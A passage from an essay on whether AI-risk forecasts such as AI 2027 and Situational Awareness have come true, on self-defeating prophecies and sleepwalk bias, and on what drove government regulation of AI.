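Outsiders have been quicker to compare the scenario with events. In April, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had contributed to the scenario's timelines, looked for political parallels. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" are sidelined or fired in May 2027. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop certain limits on its AI, though a judge later blocked the label. The resemblance is loose, because the Pentagon acted against a whole company rather than individuals inside one. FutureSearch admitted that it couldn't measure how many details were right, and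 noted that China, which has a major part in the scenario, had done little that was publicly known.

The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, tries to be more systematic by dividing the scenario into 53 predictions. It counts 27 of them (51 percent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 (26 percent) as confirmed. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises the 51 percent to 61 percent. The person who runs the tracker thinks the predictions about security and government are running early, while most of those about capabilities are late.

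Kokotajlo has been franker about the forecast in his 2021 essay that AI propaganda and censorship would drive American liberals and conservatives onto separate technology by 2026. "I basically missed this," he said in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He thinks one reason may be that tech companies stopped taking political sides so openly.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) uses a better method to grade Aschenbrenner's forecasts. It rates three of them on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. That makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

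### Prophecies that defeat themselves

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank that fails because a rumour of failure makes its customers withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1936 he had written about the opposite, a self-defeating prophecy, which helps to make itself false by prompting people to act on it. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate while workers got poorer. Socialists spread the message, workers organised, and their unions slowed the trend.

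Schubert applied the idea to catastrophes in 2016. He thought forecasters too often assume that people will walk into a disaster they can see coming, and called this "sleepwalk bias". One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that people confuse predictions with warnings. The warning "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" sounds weak because somebody always acts, so people who want action have a reason to predict the disaster outright.

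In a footnote to *AI 2027*, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, its writers denied mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped that what they described would not happen.

Schubert's readers rightly objected that people foresaw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, and both happened anyway. They added that the world may have escaped nuclear war partly by luck, and that showing forecasters are too gloomy on average would require a representative sample of old warnings, which nobody had. Schubert replied that he was claiming only a tendency, and that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters.

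Suppose neglect of AI risk was 80 percent likely without warnings and 40 percent likely with them. People give the warnings, and governments respond. The 80 percent figure describes a world without warnings, which nobody observed, so the response doesn't show that the figure was wrong. With warnings, a response was 60 percent likely.

Now suppose instead that governments respond by default, so that neglect was 40 percent likely whether or not anybody gave a warning. This also makes the response 60 percent likely, so the response can't tell us whether warnings mattered. (It does count against anyone who thought neglect was 80 percent likely *despite* the warnings.)

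A country that heard no warnings would be much better evidence. It would have a 20 percent chance of responding if warnings matter, and a 60 percent chance if governments respond by default. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely and then saw this country respond should become 75 percent confident in the default explanation.

Forecasters have another problem if their own forecast serves as the warning. Imagine that the chance of neglect falls steadily from 80 percent to 40 percent as the published forecast of neglect rises from 0 to 100 percent. If the forecast is *p*, the real chance is 0.8 − 0.4*p*, so the forecast is accurate only at about 57 percent. But people may react more abruptly, ignoring any forecast below 60 percent and acting on any other. The chance of neglect would then be 80 percent after any forecast below 60 percent and 40 percent after any other,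 so no published forecast could be accurate.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making conditional predictions more often. A pessimist could publish both figures, 80 percent without warnings and 40 percent with them. This is more honest, but only one of them can be checked in any one country. One of Barnett's critics complained that his Manifold question covered what would happen in the world, and not what would happen without intervention by people worried about AI. Barnett replied that forecasting the second was relatively valueless, because those people would almost certainly intervene. He's right if the aim is to know what is coming, but a donor deciding whether to pay for more warnings needs the forecast without intervention.

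### What moved governments?

Barnett attributed the 2023 response to the shock of impressive language models, and the timing partly supports him. Yudkowsky and others had been warning governments and researchers for years with little effect. But the best-known warnings, the open letter on a pause and the statement on extinction, came out within about six months of ChatGPT, so timing alone can't separate their effect from that of the shock.

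Readers of Barnett's essay replied that people in AI safety had put a huge amount of effort into bringing about the new policies. One reader thought that without that effort, Biden's order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document mostly about everyday harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. SB 1047 shows the involvement of AI safety advocates more clearly, because one of its sponsors was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement.

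The influence of *AI 2027* is harder to trace. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. But Vance's having read the warning does not show that he acted on it, and the administration he serves in still prefers voluntary measures.

China and the EU are the closest we have to cases where governments acted without being warned. Before ChatGPT was released, China adopted rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Advocates worried about extinction also had less influence there. This is good evidence that governments regulate new technology by default, but much weaker evidence that they regulate catastrophic risk by default, because the early measures dealt mainly with content, discrimination and other familiar harms. The EU added its duties for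 the most capable models after the warnings of 2023.

The comparison is also imperfect because a Chinese standards committee had already worried in a 2019 paper that autonomous algorithms could lead to "self-improvement", so some of these ideas had either reached Chinese officials or occurred to them independently. Still, the most plausible reading is that governments would have regulated AI without the warnings, and that the warnings did a lot to get catastrophic risk included. If so, Barnett was only partly right, having expected that governments would by default address the risk of losing control of AI.

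### When warnings backfire

Warnings about AI may also have sped up its development. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. OpenAI's founders did say that they wanted to make AI safe, though Altman may have been teasing a critic. Kokotajlo told Collier that Shane Legg had forecast AGI for the late 2020s and co-founded DeepMind because of that forecast. This is closer to Merton's bank, because the forecast encourages people to make it come true.

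These anecdotes are about the founding of companies, when a few believers with money could make a big difference. They don't show that warnings increased investment after 2022, when AI companies could attract investors by pointing to their paying customers. A vivid story about a race with China could still encourage officials to race, even if its writers hope it won't.

There is better evidence that warnings provoked opposition. Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and donors funded Leading the Future partly to stop the laws that AI safety campaigners wanted. FutureSearch also sees the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a sign that safety had become political. During that quarrel, Trump complained of "Leftwing nutjobs" at the company. But the dispute was about what the government could do with Anthropic's AI, so warnings of extinction may have had little to do with it. Most of the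 hostility has come from politicians and investors, while Republican voters still mostly want more regulation.

Schubert pointed out that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. If campaigners had believed Barnett in 2023 that governments would regulate AI by default, and had stopped pushing for it, there might have been fewer rules. Barnett wanted less public campaigning and more work on the quality of the rules, though he didn't tell campaigners to relax. MIRI and others campaigned harder instead, so nobody knows how many of the rules would have been adopted without their campaigns.
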